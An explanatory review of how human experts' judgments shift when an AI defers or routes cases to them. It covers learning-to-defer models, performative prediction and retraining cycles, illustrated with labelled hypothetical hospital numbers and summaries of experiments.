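# How experts change their judgments when an AI assists them or selects their cases

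## What do deferral models assume about human experts?

Hospitals, banks and online platforms divide some of their decisions between software and people. An AI system scores every case, such as an X-ray or a card payment, and decides those it is likely to get right. A human expert decides the rest. A deferral policy is the rule that determines who decides each case. To choose a good one, a developer has to know how often the AI and the expert each err on each sort of case. The expert's error rates usually come from unassisted decisions, made with no AI in the workflow. After launch, the expert knows that the AI has already screened the cases. She may examine the ones she receives more or less carefully, or call a case positive on weaker evidence. A performative shift is a change in experts' judgments on the same cases that is caused by deployment itself. It matters because the developer fitted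 the policy to the expert's pre-deployment judgments.

### Four ways to put an AI beside an expert

Research on experts and AI mixes four arrangements, and they leave the expert in rather different positions.

In the most familiar arrangement, the software advises the expert on every case. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, give the example of COMPAS, a program that scores the risk posed by criminal defendants. Judges use the score, among other things, to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In another arrangement, the software alerts the expert only in certain cases, such as when a patient looks likely to go into cardiac arrest, and the doctor may treat the patient or ignore the alarm. Neither arrangement takes a case away from the expert. The doctor is still responsible for patients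 who trigger no alarm, though the absence of an alarm may also influence her.

Triage uses an AI score to sort cases into those that get no human review, less review or more. Under deferral, the AI makes the final decision on some cases and passes the rest to an expert. Deferral therefore always takes cases away from the expert, while triage does so only if its lowest tier is no review at all. A scheme that sends a case to one doctor instead of two still has a human review it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, cite content moderation on Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out the easily detected material and human moderators screen what remains. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, describe online fraud detection in which analysts see perhaps 5% of purchases, the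 ones that are hardest for the model.

Deferral and advice can occur together. The fraud analysts whom Leitão and colleagues describe also see the model's score on the purchases deferred to them. Even so, a finding about advice may not apply to deferral. A judge who sees a score for every defendant can compare it with her own view in both easy and hard cases, but an analyst who gets only the hard 5% doesn't see how often the model is right about the other 95%, and may form a poor opinion of it.

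### How a model learns to defer

Deferral models grew out of selective prediction, in which a model withholds its output on cases where it is likely to be wrong. The classic version applies a fixed penalty to each withheld case, regardless of who decides it instead. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the next decision-maker's actual loss and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on a rare, non-pigmented form of the cancer. A model trained to withhold would send those images to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty and send the doctor cases that the doctor knows well.

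Training starts from past cases. For each one the developer needs the inputs x (the image, the payment record), the true outcome y and the decision that the expert made. From these, the method estimates two things for any new case: how likely the model's prediction m(x) is to be wrong, and how likely the expert's answer h(x) is to be wrong. A component known as the rejector compares them and sets a switch s, which is 0 if the AI keeps the case and 1 if it passes the case on. The whole system then has a single loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

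L = Σᵢ [ (1 − sᵢ) · ℓ(yᵢ, m(xᵢ)) + sᵢ · ℓ(yᵢ, h(xᵢ)) + sᵢ · γ ]

Here ℓ measures how bad an answer is, and γ is the penalty for taking up the expert's time. The total loss adds up the model's loss on each case it keeps and the expert's loss plus γ on each case it defers. Madras and colleagues showed that if the expert's loss were the same on every case, it could be folded into γ, leaving the older problem with a fixed penalty. Learning to defer therefore differs from that problem only because the expert's loss, the term containing h, can vary from case to case.

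Mozannar and Sontag proved that if ℓ only counts errors and deferral is free, the best rejector defers a case exactly when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the model's best answer. For example, suppose the model gives a photographed skin lesion an 85% probability of being benign, and dermatologists were right about 92% of similar photographs. The expected errors are 0.15 for the model and 0.08 for the dermatologist, so the case goes to the dermatologist. If deferral carried a penalty equivalent to 0.10 errors, the dermatologist's total would be 0.18 and the model would keep the case.

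Mozannar and Sontag train one network both to classify cases and to decide when to defer to the expert, by treating "defer" as an extra label. When the expert got a training case right, the loss rewards both the correct label and deferring. When the expert got it wrong, the loss rewards only the correct label. The only information the method uses about the expert is therefore whether they got each training case right.

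Training the model and the rejector together lets the model be bad at cases it will never have to decide. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, saw this on slides of lymph-node tissue, where the task was to find breast cancer that had spread. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region that held only 10% of the slides. A model trained on its own had an error rate of 29% there, and joint training reduced that to zero. The jointly trained model made more errors in another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect. This trade-off is good as long as the pathologists stay almost perfect, but if they became less careful on those slides, the model would be a worse backup than one trained on its own.

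### Where the human numbers come from

Much of the early work used no human experts. Madras and colleagues cited the difficulty of getting real decision data and simulated decision-makers with a second classifier that had some extra information. Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts for chest X-rays and hate speech. For one image task, they had fifty crowdworker labels per picture and simulated an average annotator by drawing from those labels.

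Wilder and colleagues used only judgments that real people had made before the system existed. During training, these "logged human responses" stand in for the answers a person would give when consulted. One set came from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort pictures of galaxies, and a single volunteer's label served as the human answer. The other came from a panel of pathologists who had read lymph-node slides under realistic time pressure for an earlier research challenge. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) point out in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* that none of these people knew while labelling that their answers would be used in a human-AI team.

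*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) came closest to including human behaviour in the formula. It modelled human error as f(x, k), where k is the effort put into case x. The data were photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for diabetic eye disease. Doctors working alone erred on about 5.5% of images and the algorithm on about 4%. Giving the algorithm some of the images and putting the freed effort into the rest reduced the error to about 3.5%.

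But a planner sets k in this formula. It does not describe what a doctor chooses to do on learning that an algorithm has taken the other images. The data could not have shown that, because "more effort" meant averaging the grades of more doctors, all of whom had graded independently. Raghu and colleagues note that doctors might use an algorithm's prediction in forming their own answer, which would change their error rate in ways that are difficult to model in advance. They did try some simple ways of combining the predictions with the doctors' grades, and their conclusions held, but they did this by computer, without any doctor taking part.

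The gains in this work are small. In Mozannar and Sontag's test with crowdworker labels, the combined system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.2% for the simulated annotator alone, and it deferred about 48% of the pictures to the annotator. If human accuracy on those deferred pictures fell by a little over two percentage points, the advantage would be erased.

### The expert as a fixed function

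In the deferral models discussed here, an expert's answer depends on the case, and perhaps on private information or chance, but not on the rule that sent the case. This assumption is easy to miss because it is built into the notation. Madras and colleagues call the decision-maker's function "a fixed, unknown black-box". *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) uses a list of "pre-defined" experts, each represented as a function of the case. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes the standard arrangement as one in which the router picks an expert and uses that expert's answer unchanged.

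After deployment the accurate expression is longer. The expert's answer is

h(x, policy, message)

where the policy is the rule that routes cases and the message is whatever the expert hears about this one: that the AI deferred, what it predicted, both or neither. Fitting a deferral model to unassisted decisions amounts to assuming that h(x, policy, message) = h(x) for every policy and every message.

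Work on advice does not make this simplification. Bordt and von Luxburg model the human's action as a function of the machine's recommendation and the human's private information. Work on deferral presumably leaves out the machine's message because the AI offers no answer on a deferred case, so the expert seems to be working alone. But the deferral itself can be informative. A fraud analyst who knows that the software clears ordinary purchases can infer that a purchase sent to her is probably unusual before she reads the details.

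Three things about the expert can move.

Effort is the time and attention an expert gives a case. For example, a copy-editor reads a page faster when she knows a spell-checker has already checked it.

An expert's criterion is the amount of evidence she needs before she says "yes". A stadium guard who sees only the bags a scanner has flagged will need less evidence to open one than if he saw every bag.

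Reliance is how far an expert's decision moves toward the AI's output. For example, a driver relies on a satnav if she would have gone straight on but turns left because it shows a left turn.

Each of these can change in either direction. The copy-editor, for example, would probably slow down if the software had marked the page as doubtful. These changes can also occur together, since someone who relies on the AI's answer may well look less closely.

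The assumption is safe if routed cases reach experts in their usual queue and nobody can tell that an AI chose them, because the policy and the message then cannot affect the answer. This is feasible in an experiment but harder to maintain in a live service, where staff can see that nineteen out of twenty cases are missing.

Researchers have noticed this problem but have not resolved it. Bondi and colleagues found that earlier work assumed either that human behaviour stays the same or that the decision-maker maximises utility, and they went on to test the assumption by experiment. Leitão and colleagues list changes in decision-makers' behaviour among the omissions of learning to defer, alongside performative prediction, the general problem of models that alter what they predict. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, still describe most of the field as assuming fixed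 expert reliability. Their own method tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and adjusts deferrals accordingly. It is meant to handle fluctuations over time from fatigue and cognitive biases. Such a method might detect a reaction to the AI once it affected the expert's record, but it could not forecast how experts would respond to an untried policy.

### A changed judgment or a changed set of cases

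An expert's error rate can jump when an AI starts selecting her cases, even if she would judge each case as she did before. Suppose an analyst is right on 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, and nine cases in ten are easy. Her overall accuracy is about 97%. If the AI then takes all the easy cases, her accuracy falls to 80% because only the hard ones are left.

Learning to defer can in principle handle that, because it estimates the expert's error separately for each kind of case, but it needs enough past decisions on the hard kind. Other methods, including one in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023), address future cases that differ from the historical ones. These corrections change how much weight each x gets, but they don't account for an h that gives a different answer for the same x.

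A change in cases and a change in judgment are hard to separate in practice, because the first can cause the second. The stadium guard lowers his criterion because of what now comes down the belt. The test of whether his judgment changed is still whether he would have opened the same bag before the scanner arrived. Comparing average error rates before and after launch cannot show this.

### Why developers make the assumption

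Developers of deferral models use decisions that experts made without the AI, mostly because they have no other data. They can't collect decisions made with the AI's help until it is in use, and they have to choose a deferral policy before then. The older decisions are already on file, in hospital records or moderation logs, and are easy to reuse.

Mozannar and Sontag note that collecting new expert labels for an entire dataset may be prohibitively expensive. They suggest labelling a small part of the data and using it to predict the expert's mistakes on the rest. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lists several methods that need fewer expert annotations. Collecting a separate set of labels for every combination of policy and message would be infeasible. The rejector changes at each step of training, so a developer who took h(x, policy, message) literally would have to ask the experts for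 new labels thousands of times during training.

The mathematics also gets harder when the expert reacts to the policy as a whole, because whether to defer one lesion then depends on which other lesions the system defers. With a fixed h, the best choice for each case depends only on that case, which is why Mozannar and Sontag's rule is so short.

In partial defence, Madras and colleagues argue that human decision-makers share common tendencies, so a model trained on some people's decisions could work with others. That may be true, but similarity between doctors is not evidence that a doctor decides the same way with the AI as without it. If anything, shared tendencies would lead doctors to shift their judgments in the same direction when they use the AI.

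Data from a live system is of limited use for training a deferral model. Leitão and colleagues point out that learning to defer requires a human decision on every training case, while a running system collects decisions only on the cases it defers. In fraud detection, these are the purchases on which the model was least confident, so a developer cannot safely extrapolate from them to the rest. The decisions also all come from analysts who already knew about the AI and were working under the one policy and one message then in force.

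## What happens to a deferral model when its experts react to it?

Some predictions change the thing they predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge him a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem a general mathematical form. The idea is much older, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces it to work on economic forecasting in the 1920s. Machine-learning developers had mostly treated the effect as drift in their data and retrained their models whenever it happened. Deferral to experts who react to the model is a special case in which the experts' answers change.

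### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution D, which Perdomo and colleagues replace with D(θ), the distribution that results when the model with parameters θ is in use. The parameters are all the numbers that training adjusts, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on one example z.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

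θ_PO = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The difficulty is that θ appears twice. Changing the model changes both the predictions and the data, and the developer doesn't know in advance how the data will change.

A performatively stable model meets a weaker condition:

θ_PS = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Here the data stay fixed while the developer compares alternatives. If she deploys θ_PS, collects fresh data and retrains, she gets θ_PS back. Perdomo (2025) explains in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that one cannot refute a stable model's optimality using the data it induces. But those data came from one deployment, and a different model might have led to better data.

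Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when nobody makes a prediction, and every point by which a prediction exceeds 50% adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. A model that predicts 70% raises the chance to 74%. Retraining the model moves its prediction to 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and further retraining soon settles on the stable model, which predicts 75%. The optimal model predicts about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. Its squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

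Retraining settles down in this example because the coin reacts weakly and smoothly. The general result depends on three quantities. The first, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The second, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model changes. The third, γ, measures how strongly the loss curves upwards on every side of its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

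ε < γ / β

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. The paper also shows that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions on the data and the loss is missing.

A stable model may be good enough when reactions are weak. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound allows a large distance when people react strongly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable solutions can be far from optimal, so they looked for ways to minimise the deployed loss directly.

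### Only the human answers move

A bank's model can change both its applicants' finances and whether they repay. Deferral is simpler because a hospital's policy affects only the doctor's answer, not the X-ray or the true diagnosis. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* describes a similar case, "outcome performativity", in which the inputs stay fixed but the outcomes change. In deferral, the outcomes stay fixed too.

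The definitions carry over with a small change of notation. Let a(x) be the AI's chance of error on case x, and let e_π(x) be the expert's chance of error on that case while policy π is in use. A developer who has data from policy π and wants to evaluate another policy, π′, computes

L(π, π′) = average over all cases of [ (1 − s′(x)) · a(x) + s′(x) · e_π(x) ]

where s′(x) is the same switch as in the learning-to-defer loss, now set by π′. Policy π is stable if no π′ gives a lower L(π, π′). It is optimal if no other policy has a lower loss on its own data, L(π, π). Learning to defer normally uses neither calculation, because it puts the expert's unassisted error, e₀(x), where e_π(x) should be.

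The original theory does not include e₀. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues never consider the situation in which no model is in use, so their framework cannot define the effect of deploying one. For experts, this baseline is essential because a performative shift can only be measured against it.

None of this requires experts to game the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that data can shift without deliberate manipulation. The assumption that the true answers stay fixed is less safe. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient, she may prevent the illness the AI predicted, and the alert will have changed the outcome as well as her judgment.

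### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans to read, 600 of them easy, 250 medium and 150 hard. The developer is choosing between a broad policy, which defers the medium and hard scans to doctors, and a narrow policy, which defers only the hard ones. These invented error rates include two columns that the developer cannot see before launch:

| Scans | AI | Doctors, unassisted | Doctors under the broad policy | Doctors under the narrow policy |
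|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy | 2% | 5% | AI decides | AI decides |
| 250 medium | 12% | 10% | 15% | AI decides |
| 150 hard | 30% | 20% | 22% | 17% |

Using the unassisted figures, the developer expects the broad policy to produce 12 AI errors on easy scans, 25 human errors on medium scans and 30 human errors on hard ones, for a total of 67, or 6.7%. The narrow policy should produce 12 AI errors on easy scans, 30 AI errors on medium scans and 30 human errors on hard ones, for a total of 72, or 7.2%. Both look better than the AI alone (8.7%) or the doctors alone (8.5%), and she launches the broad policy.

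The doctors now know that an AI has examined the scans first. Perhaps they assume that anything it passed on must be suspicious, and so they see disease in medium scans that are normal. They get 15% of medium scans and 22% of hard scans wrong. The errors come to 12 + 37.5 + 33 = 82.5, so the team's real error rate is 8.25%, barely better than the doctors' rate without AI.

Under the narrow policy, the doctors would have received only hard scans and read them more carefully than before, with an error rate of 17%. The total would have been 12 + 30 + 25.5 = 67.5 errors, or 6.75%. This reverses the ranking, since the policy that looked better by five errors is worse by fifteen.

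Half of that fifteen-error difference comes from the hard scans, which go to doctors under both policies. Deferring medium scans makes the doctors worse at hard ones, and a developer who decides about each kind of scan separately will miss this effect. A rise of just two percentage points in the doctors' error rate on medium scans alone would eliminate the broad policy's expected advantage.

### Retraining in circles

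The obvious response to a disappointing launch is to retrain on the new data. Under the broad policy, the doctors got 15% of medium scans wrong, compared with 12% for the AI, so retraining returns those scans to the AI. It leaves the hard scans with the doctors, who are still better at them than the AI. The result is the narrow policy, with a forecast error rate of 7.5%. The actual rate is 6.75%, because the doctors also improve on the hard scans.

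The developer now has no new human answers on medium scans. To get some, she runs a blind audit, slipping a sample of medium scans into the doctors' queue without marking them. The doctors get 10% of these wrong, compared with 12% for the AI. Combined with the doctors' 17% on hard scans, this gives a forecast error rate of 6.25% for the broad policy. She switches back to that policy, the doctors react as they did the first time, and the error rate returns to 8.25%. After the next round of data, she returns to the narrow policy. If she retrains at regular intervals, the system alternates between the two policies indefinitely, with an average error rate of 7.5%.

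The developer's measurements are correct. Doctors misread 15% of medium scans under the broad policy and 10% under the narrow one. Her mistake is to assume that the error rate will stay the same when she changes the policy. The data from each policy make the other look better, so a developer who relies on retraining will keep switching between them, even though the narrow policy is better.

Pooling all the past data does not fix this. If the developer collects the same number of human answers on medium scans in every period, she will switch policies whenever the pooled error rate crosses 12%. In the long run she will use the broad policy about 40% of the time, with an average error of 7.35%.

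If the developer skips the audit, the cycle stops. She has no new evidence about medium scans, so she keeps the old estimate of 15%, and the AI's 12% still looks better. The system settles on the narrow policy, which is the right choice only by luck. If doctors who saw only hard scans became discouraged and got 28% of them wrong instead of 17%, the narrow policy would have an error rate of 8.4%, worse than the broad policy's 8.25%. The developer would still keep the narrow policy, because her estimate for medium scans would never change.

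Gaps like this are normal because a live system collects human answers only on the cases it defers. Mou and Wynn fill them by carrying the expert's last observed result forward until the next deferral.

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied a similar gap in lending, where a bank sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. They proved that retraining on accepted applicants alone can move the model arbitrarily far from the stable one. In their proof, the bank accepts only a tenth of applicants, all of whom repay. Retraining on this group pushes the model to the most extreme version of its rule, which treats the other nine-tenths as likely defaulters even though they would have repaid too. This happens even though nobody reacts to the model. The bank's policy keeps it from seeing the outcomes it would need to correct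 that policy, just as the hospital's policy keeps it from seeing the doctors' answers it would need.

### Why yes-or-no deferral defeats the convergence result

The convergence result requires that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. But each case is either deferred or not, so a tiny change in an estimate can move a whole group of cases. In the hospital, lowering the doctors' estimated error on medium scans from 12.1% to 11.9% would send all 250 of those scans to the doctors.

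Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. In their example, Wisconsin schools gave extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a set level, and the actual chance of graduating jumped at that level.

Perdomo and colleagues had already shown that a jump in how outcomes respond to a model can keep retraining from settling. In their example, the model is a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if that number is below one half and 0 otherwise. A developer who sees only 1s retrains the model to 1, which makes all the outcomes 0. She then retrains it to 0, which makes all the outcomes 1 again. No stable model exists, although the model at one half is optimal. The hospital's two policies alternate for the same reason.

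In practice, the change may be less abrupt than in the example with three groups. If scans vary evenly in difficulty and the developer moves the cutoff slightly, only a few scans move between the AI and the doctors, and the doctors may not notice. The change is largest when many cases have similar scores, or when the hospital announces that the AI now handles a whole category.

Retraining would still fail here even if the doctors reacted gradually, because the convergence result also needs a loss that curves upwards around its minimum, and a count of errors does not. Suppose the hospital can defer a random share of the medium scans, and the doctors' error rate on them rises in a straight line from 10% when the share is close to zero to 15% when it is 100%. At a share of 40%, the doctors and the AI both err on 12%, so the developer has no reason to change the policy, and it is stable. But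 retraining does not lead to this policy. At a share of 30%, the doctors make fewer errors than the AI, so the retrained policy defers every medium scan, and at 50% they make more, so it defers none. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can fail in this way however weak the reaction is.

The stable share of 40% doesn't minimize the team's error either. If the doctors' error on hard scans also rises in a straight line, from 17% to 22%, the team's error is 7.05% at that share, compared with 6.75% when the model defers no medium scans.

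Mozannar and Sontag train with a smooth, convex substitute for the error count, which makes training easier. But the deployed system must still either defer each case or keep it, and the doctors react to what it does.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) showed that once the convergence condition fails even slightly, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. If the loss is convex, the developer can always reach a stable mixture, even if people's reactions change abruptly when the model changes slightly.

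The drawback is the number of launches required. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces it to roughly the number of model parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision, and shows that no method can do much better in the worst case when the precision is high. A hospital might manage enough launches for a policy with two or three adjustable cutoffs, but not for a neural network with a million parameters, whose loss isn't convex anyway. Each launch must also last long enough for the doctors to notice the new policy and react.

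### An experiment with knapsacks

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) studied a theory of this kind with real people in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. Their AI gives advice rather than deferring, so it recommends an answer to every problem and a person makes the final decision. A firm then trains its next model on those decisions because finding the true answers would cost too much.

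Their main tool is the collaborative characteristic function, which gives the quality of people's decisions for each level of model quality:

Δ(U) = U + δ

U is the quality of the model's answers, measured against the truth, and δ is how much people raise or lower that quality. If the firm's next model copies people's decisions perfectly, it starts at quality U + δ. Suppose a model's quality is 70% and people raise it to 80%. The next model starts at 80%, people might raise that to 85%, and the improvement continues until δ reaches zero. If people instead lower quality from 80% to 75%, the next model starts at 75% and quality keeps falling until it reaches a stable point. The firm cannot easily tell whether quality is rising or falling, because it judges each model by how well it matches people's decisions, and the match is perfect in both cases.

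Sühr and colleagues estimated part of this function with the knapsack problem. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to pack the most valuable set within a weight limit. A computer can find the best answer, so the researchers could score each attempt as a percentage of the maximum value. The analysis covers 1,289 of the 1,408 people in the UK who each completed ten problems.

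Bonuses made no detectable difference to participants' performance. Those with no bonus averaged 89.7% of the maximum, and those who earned 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70% averaged between 88.6% and 90%. But Sühr and colleagues varied the bonus only among people who had no AI advice, so the result can't show whether money changes how people use advice.

Other participants, all on the 10-pence bonus, saw recommendations from one of six models, whose average quality ranged from 72% to 92%. People with the weakest model reached 89.4%, against 90.9% for those with no model, a difference that could be due to chance. People with the strongest model reached 92.6%. Participants improved on the weakest model by more than 17 points but on the strongest by only about half a point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers therefore estimated that, with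 repeated retraining, performance would settle at about 92% of the maximum value.

The evidence for that estimate is weak. The strongest model tested was also at 92%, so the equilibrium is at the edge of the data. When the researchers counted only perfect solutions, people improved on every model and no equilibrium appeared within the range tested. To save money, the researchers had also trained all six models on optimal solutions, so no model learned from people whom an earlier model had influenced. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated the loop and did not run it.

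The findings on reliance are firmer. The screen showed the value of the model's solution next to that of the participant's own, yet participants sometimes submitted the worse one. They followed better models more often, but when they departed from a better model, their own answer was more likely to be worse than the model's. Time spent per problem showed no clear pattern across the groups, although participants without AI thought they would have tried less hard with it.

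A knapsack task leaves out most of what makes an expert's reaction interesting. Nearly 97% of the participants had never heard of the problem, so they had no professional habits for the AI to disturb. They could compare two totals to see whether their solution beat the AI's, but a radiologist has no such quick check on her diagnosis. She may also know things about the patient that the model doesn't, and she may face a complaint if she misses a cancer. Packing a knapsack involves no yes-or-no judgment, so the task cannot show whether people change their criterion for saying yes. Most importantly, the AI never took any problems away, so participants had no reason to wonder why they had received a particular one.

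### Theories that let the expert react

Recent theoretical models have begun to let experts change, though each allows only some kinds of change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets accuracy and availability change over time, and in its hardest test an expert can drift between perfect accuracy and guessing. As in Mou and Wynn's work, the policy does not cause these changes. If it did, an algorithm that tracks them could make poor assignments. In the hospital, it would take medium scans away from the doctors when their errors rose, then send the scans back once the doctors recovered.

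*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) takes people's reactions into account when training an AI adviser. An adviser that specialises in correcting people's mistakes will often disagree with them and may lose their trust, while one that agrees with them keeps their trust but reinforces their errors. The proposed system combines a model of each type. It raised team accuracy by up to 9% over an AI trained only for its own accuracy, and by up to 6% over a single model trained on the predicted reaction. As in the knapsack study, the AI advises on cases that people decide anyway.

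Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, come closest to the deferral problem. Their system decides whether to consult a human, what to show her about the AI's output, and how to combine her answer with the AI's. They call people "impressionable" because the distribution of their answers depends on what they see. The system learns the likely outcomes of each action in each case from records of past interactions, then picks the action with the lowest expected loss, which includes a penalty for using the human's time. If that penalty changes later, the developer can adjust the policy without retraining. In three sets of experiments, including one with recorded interactions between radiologists and an AI, the resulting policies did at least as well as the alternatives.

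In the notation h(x, policy, message), Gao and colleagues let the expert's answer depend on the case and the message but not on the rest of the policy. Under this assumption, a doctor shown the same hard scan with the same message at two hospitals would have the same error rate at both, even if one of them also sends her every medium scan. In the worked example the two rates differ, at 22% and 17%, and that difference accounts for half of the gap between the two policies. The method also needs past records that cover the messages under consideration, and a hospital that has never told its doctors anything about deferral will not have them.

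## What do experts infer when an AI hands them a case?

A doctor who receives a scan from an AI knows before she looks at it that the AI did not decide the case on its own. How much she should infer from this depends on which scans the AI decides without a doctor.

### What routing is worth as evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital screens 10,000 people for a disease that 2% of them have. The AI clears 7,000 scans and sends the other 3,000 to doctors. It wrongly clears 10 of the 200 ill patients, or 5%. The other 190 are among the 3,000 sent to doctors, so 6.3% of the patients in that group are ill, instead of 2%.

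Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in odds, meaning the number of ill patients for each well one:

odds after routing = odds before routing × P(routed if ill) / P(routed if well)

Before routing, the odds that a patient is ill are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The AI routes 95% of ill patients and about 29% of well ones, so the odds for a routed patient are about 3.3 times as high, or roughly 1 to 15.

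A rise in the prior chance of disease from 2% to 6.3% can decide a borderline case. Suppose a scan shows a shadow that is 15 times as common in ill people as in well people. A doctor working without AI should put the chance of disease at 23%. If an AI sent her the scan for reasons unrelated to the shadow, she should put it at 50%. She might well order a biopsy at 50% but not at 23%.

This is a performative shift, and the doctor is right to make it. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by finding more rational experts, because even a perfectly rational doctor would decide differently than she would unassisted.

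The doctor would have to adjust again whenever the policy changed. If the hospital made the AI more cautious, so that it cleared only 4,000 scans, including 2 from ill patients, the doctors would get 6,000 scans, including 198 from ill patients. The disease would then be present in 3.3% of their cases, and routing would multiply the odds of disease by only 1.7. A doctor can't tell this from the scan, so she needs to know how many scans the AI clears and how many ill patients it misses, or get enough feedback on her own cases to learn how often the disease turns up.

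### Counting the same evidence twice

The factor of 3.3 applies before the doctor looks at the scan. Once she looks, she may see what led the AI to route it to her.

In an extreme case, the AI routes every scan with a certain pale patch to a doctor and clears every scan without one. The patch then appears in 95% of ill patients and 29% of well ones. A doctor working alone who saw the patch would multiply the odds of disease by 3.3 and put the chance at 6.3%. A doctor who gets the scan from the AI should arrive at the same 6.3%, since the AI used only the patch to select it. But if she raises the odds once because the AI sent her the scan and again because she sees the patch, she arrives at 18%, almost three times the correct figure.

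She can avoid this mistake by asking how well the patch separates ill from well patients within her own pile. Here it doesn't separate them at all, because every scan in the pile has the patch. At the other extreme, the AI might respond to something she can't see, such as a faint texture unrelated to the patch, and then 18% would be correct. Most real cases probably fall between these extremes, and an expert who doesn't know what the AI responds to can't tell where.

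### Hard, suspicious or clear

So far the doctor has known what kind of system she is working with. An expert who knows only that an AI passed her a case can interpret the handoff in at least three ways.

An expert who is handed a case by an AI may infer that the case is hard. This is the natural reading of selective prediction, and it was accurate for the model that Bondi and colleagues used to look for animals in wildlife photographs. The model was right about 97.8% of the images it kept and would have been right about only 57.7% of those it deferred. Of the 1,297 deferred images, 603 contained an animal and 694 did not, so the sensible reaction to a deferral was to look harder, since it gave almost no hint about whether an animal was there.

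The expert may infer that the case is suspicious, as in the screening example. That inference is reasonable when the triage system clears the cases with the lowest risk scores, and it justifies a lower criterion for saying yes.

These two readings can both be right when positive cases are rare. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, of which only 3.2% showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the test images had the same 3.2% share, 12% to 16% of the deferred X-rays showed the condition, and deferral multiplied the odds by 4 to 5.5. All three methods select images because the model's confidence is low or a person is predicted to do better, not for signs of disease. But a model tends to be less confident about a condition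 that was rare in its training data, so a radiologist who knew only that the model's confidence was low would still have good reason to suspect a collapsed lung.

An expert may instead infer that the AI found nothing. People reasonably infer this when a metal detector stays silent, because it beeps only for metal. The same inference is wrong for a deferral system, which may have withheld a positive prediction. An expert who makes it will demand more evidence than usual before saying yes, whereas she would demand less if she thought the case was suspicious.

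### Does it help to know that the AI deferred?

Bondi and colleagues tested the effect of the message itself. They recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The model had deferred all 80, though the participants didn't know that. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both.

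Participants who saw only the deferral note were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message. Bondi and colleagues believe that people took the note to mean the image was difficult, and so concentrated more. That would be the correct way to read the note, but the researchers' explanation is still a guess, and they suggest that later experiments record response times to help check it.

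The 58.4% doesn't measure unassisted judgment, because every participant had read about the AI and practised with its help on ten examples, and they saw deferral notes on half the photographs in the main task. They may have taken a missing note to mean that the AI had found the photograph easy. The experiment shows that the note changes people's answers, but it can't show whether people do better or worse with such a system than with no AI.

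Showing participants the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. On images that the model got wrong, participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Under the other messages, they were right on 50.6% of those images.

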